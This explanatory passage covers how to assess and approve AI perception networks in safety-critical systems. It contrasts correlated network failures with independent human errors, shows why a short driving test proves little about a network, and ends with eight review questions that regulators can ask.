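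People and networks fail differently even when their average error rates are equal. Suppose 100 plants face the same 100 kinds of disturbance, and each human crew independently misjudges 1% of them. About one crew in 100 then gets any given kind wrong. If all the plants use the same network and it gets one kind wrong, the error occurs at every plant. The average is still 1%, but a storm that caused this disturbance across a region could disable the function at every plant there at once.

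Human errors are not fully independent either, since crews share training and written procedures. One advantage of shared faults is that developers who find a fault in one copy can correct it in all of them. Whether this makes up for the risk depends on the first failure being survivable and the others happening later.

Lohn treats AI as software partly for these reasons. Authorities license people through examinations, supervised experience and continuing fitness checks, all designed for humans. The variety among people gives some protection against the same failure across a whole fleet, but it also makes testing every operator in depth too slow and expensive. Every copy of a network may share a fault, but developers can test the one design thoroughly. Lohn considers licensing AI as an operator a promising subject for research, not a near-term solution.

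A driving test shows why the procedures do not transfer easily. By the 3/n rule, forty minutes without a failure supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 4.5 per hour. Examiners can accept such a short test because they already know a great deal about people. Someone who handles ordinary traffic well will almost certainly recognise a child in a carnival costume, but a network that drives equally well for forty minutes may not.

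A comparison with people is most convincing when it covers the results of a whole system over a long period. Waymo's crash record does this, but it is evidence only of that fleet's safety in similar conditions, and does not establish that Waymo's detector would be safe in a different car.

### Questions to answer before accepting

EASA's September 2026 paper suggests questions that authorities can ask about an AI system's purpose, evidence, human role and monitoring. For a perception network, a reviewer should at least be able to answer these:

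1. What does the function do, and what happens if it stops working or gives a believable wrong answer?
2. What failure rate does that function require, and is the limit per hour, per flight or per demand?
3. How often does the network make dangerous errors on inputs like those in service, and what is the upper confidence bound?
4. How often does an error last through a whole encounter, so that further images do not help?
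5. What share of those errors do the other sensors, monitors and people catch when tested on the same encounters?
6. Which conditions does the approval cover, and what takes over when they end?
7. Which evidence remains valid after the developers retrain the network?
8. Who checks its performance in service, and what result would make them withdraw it?
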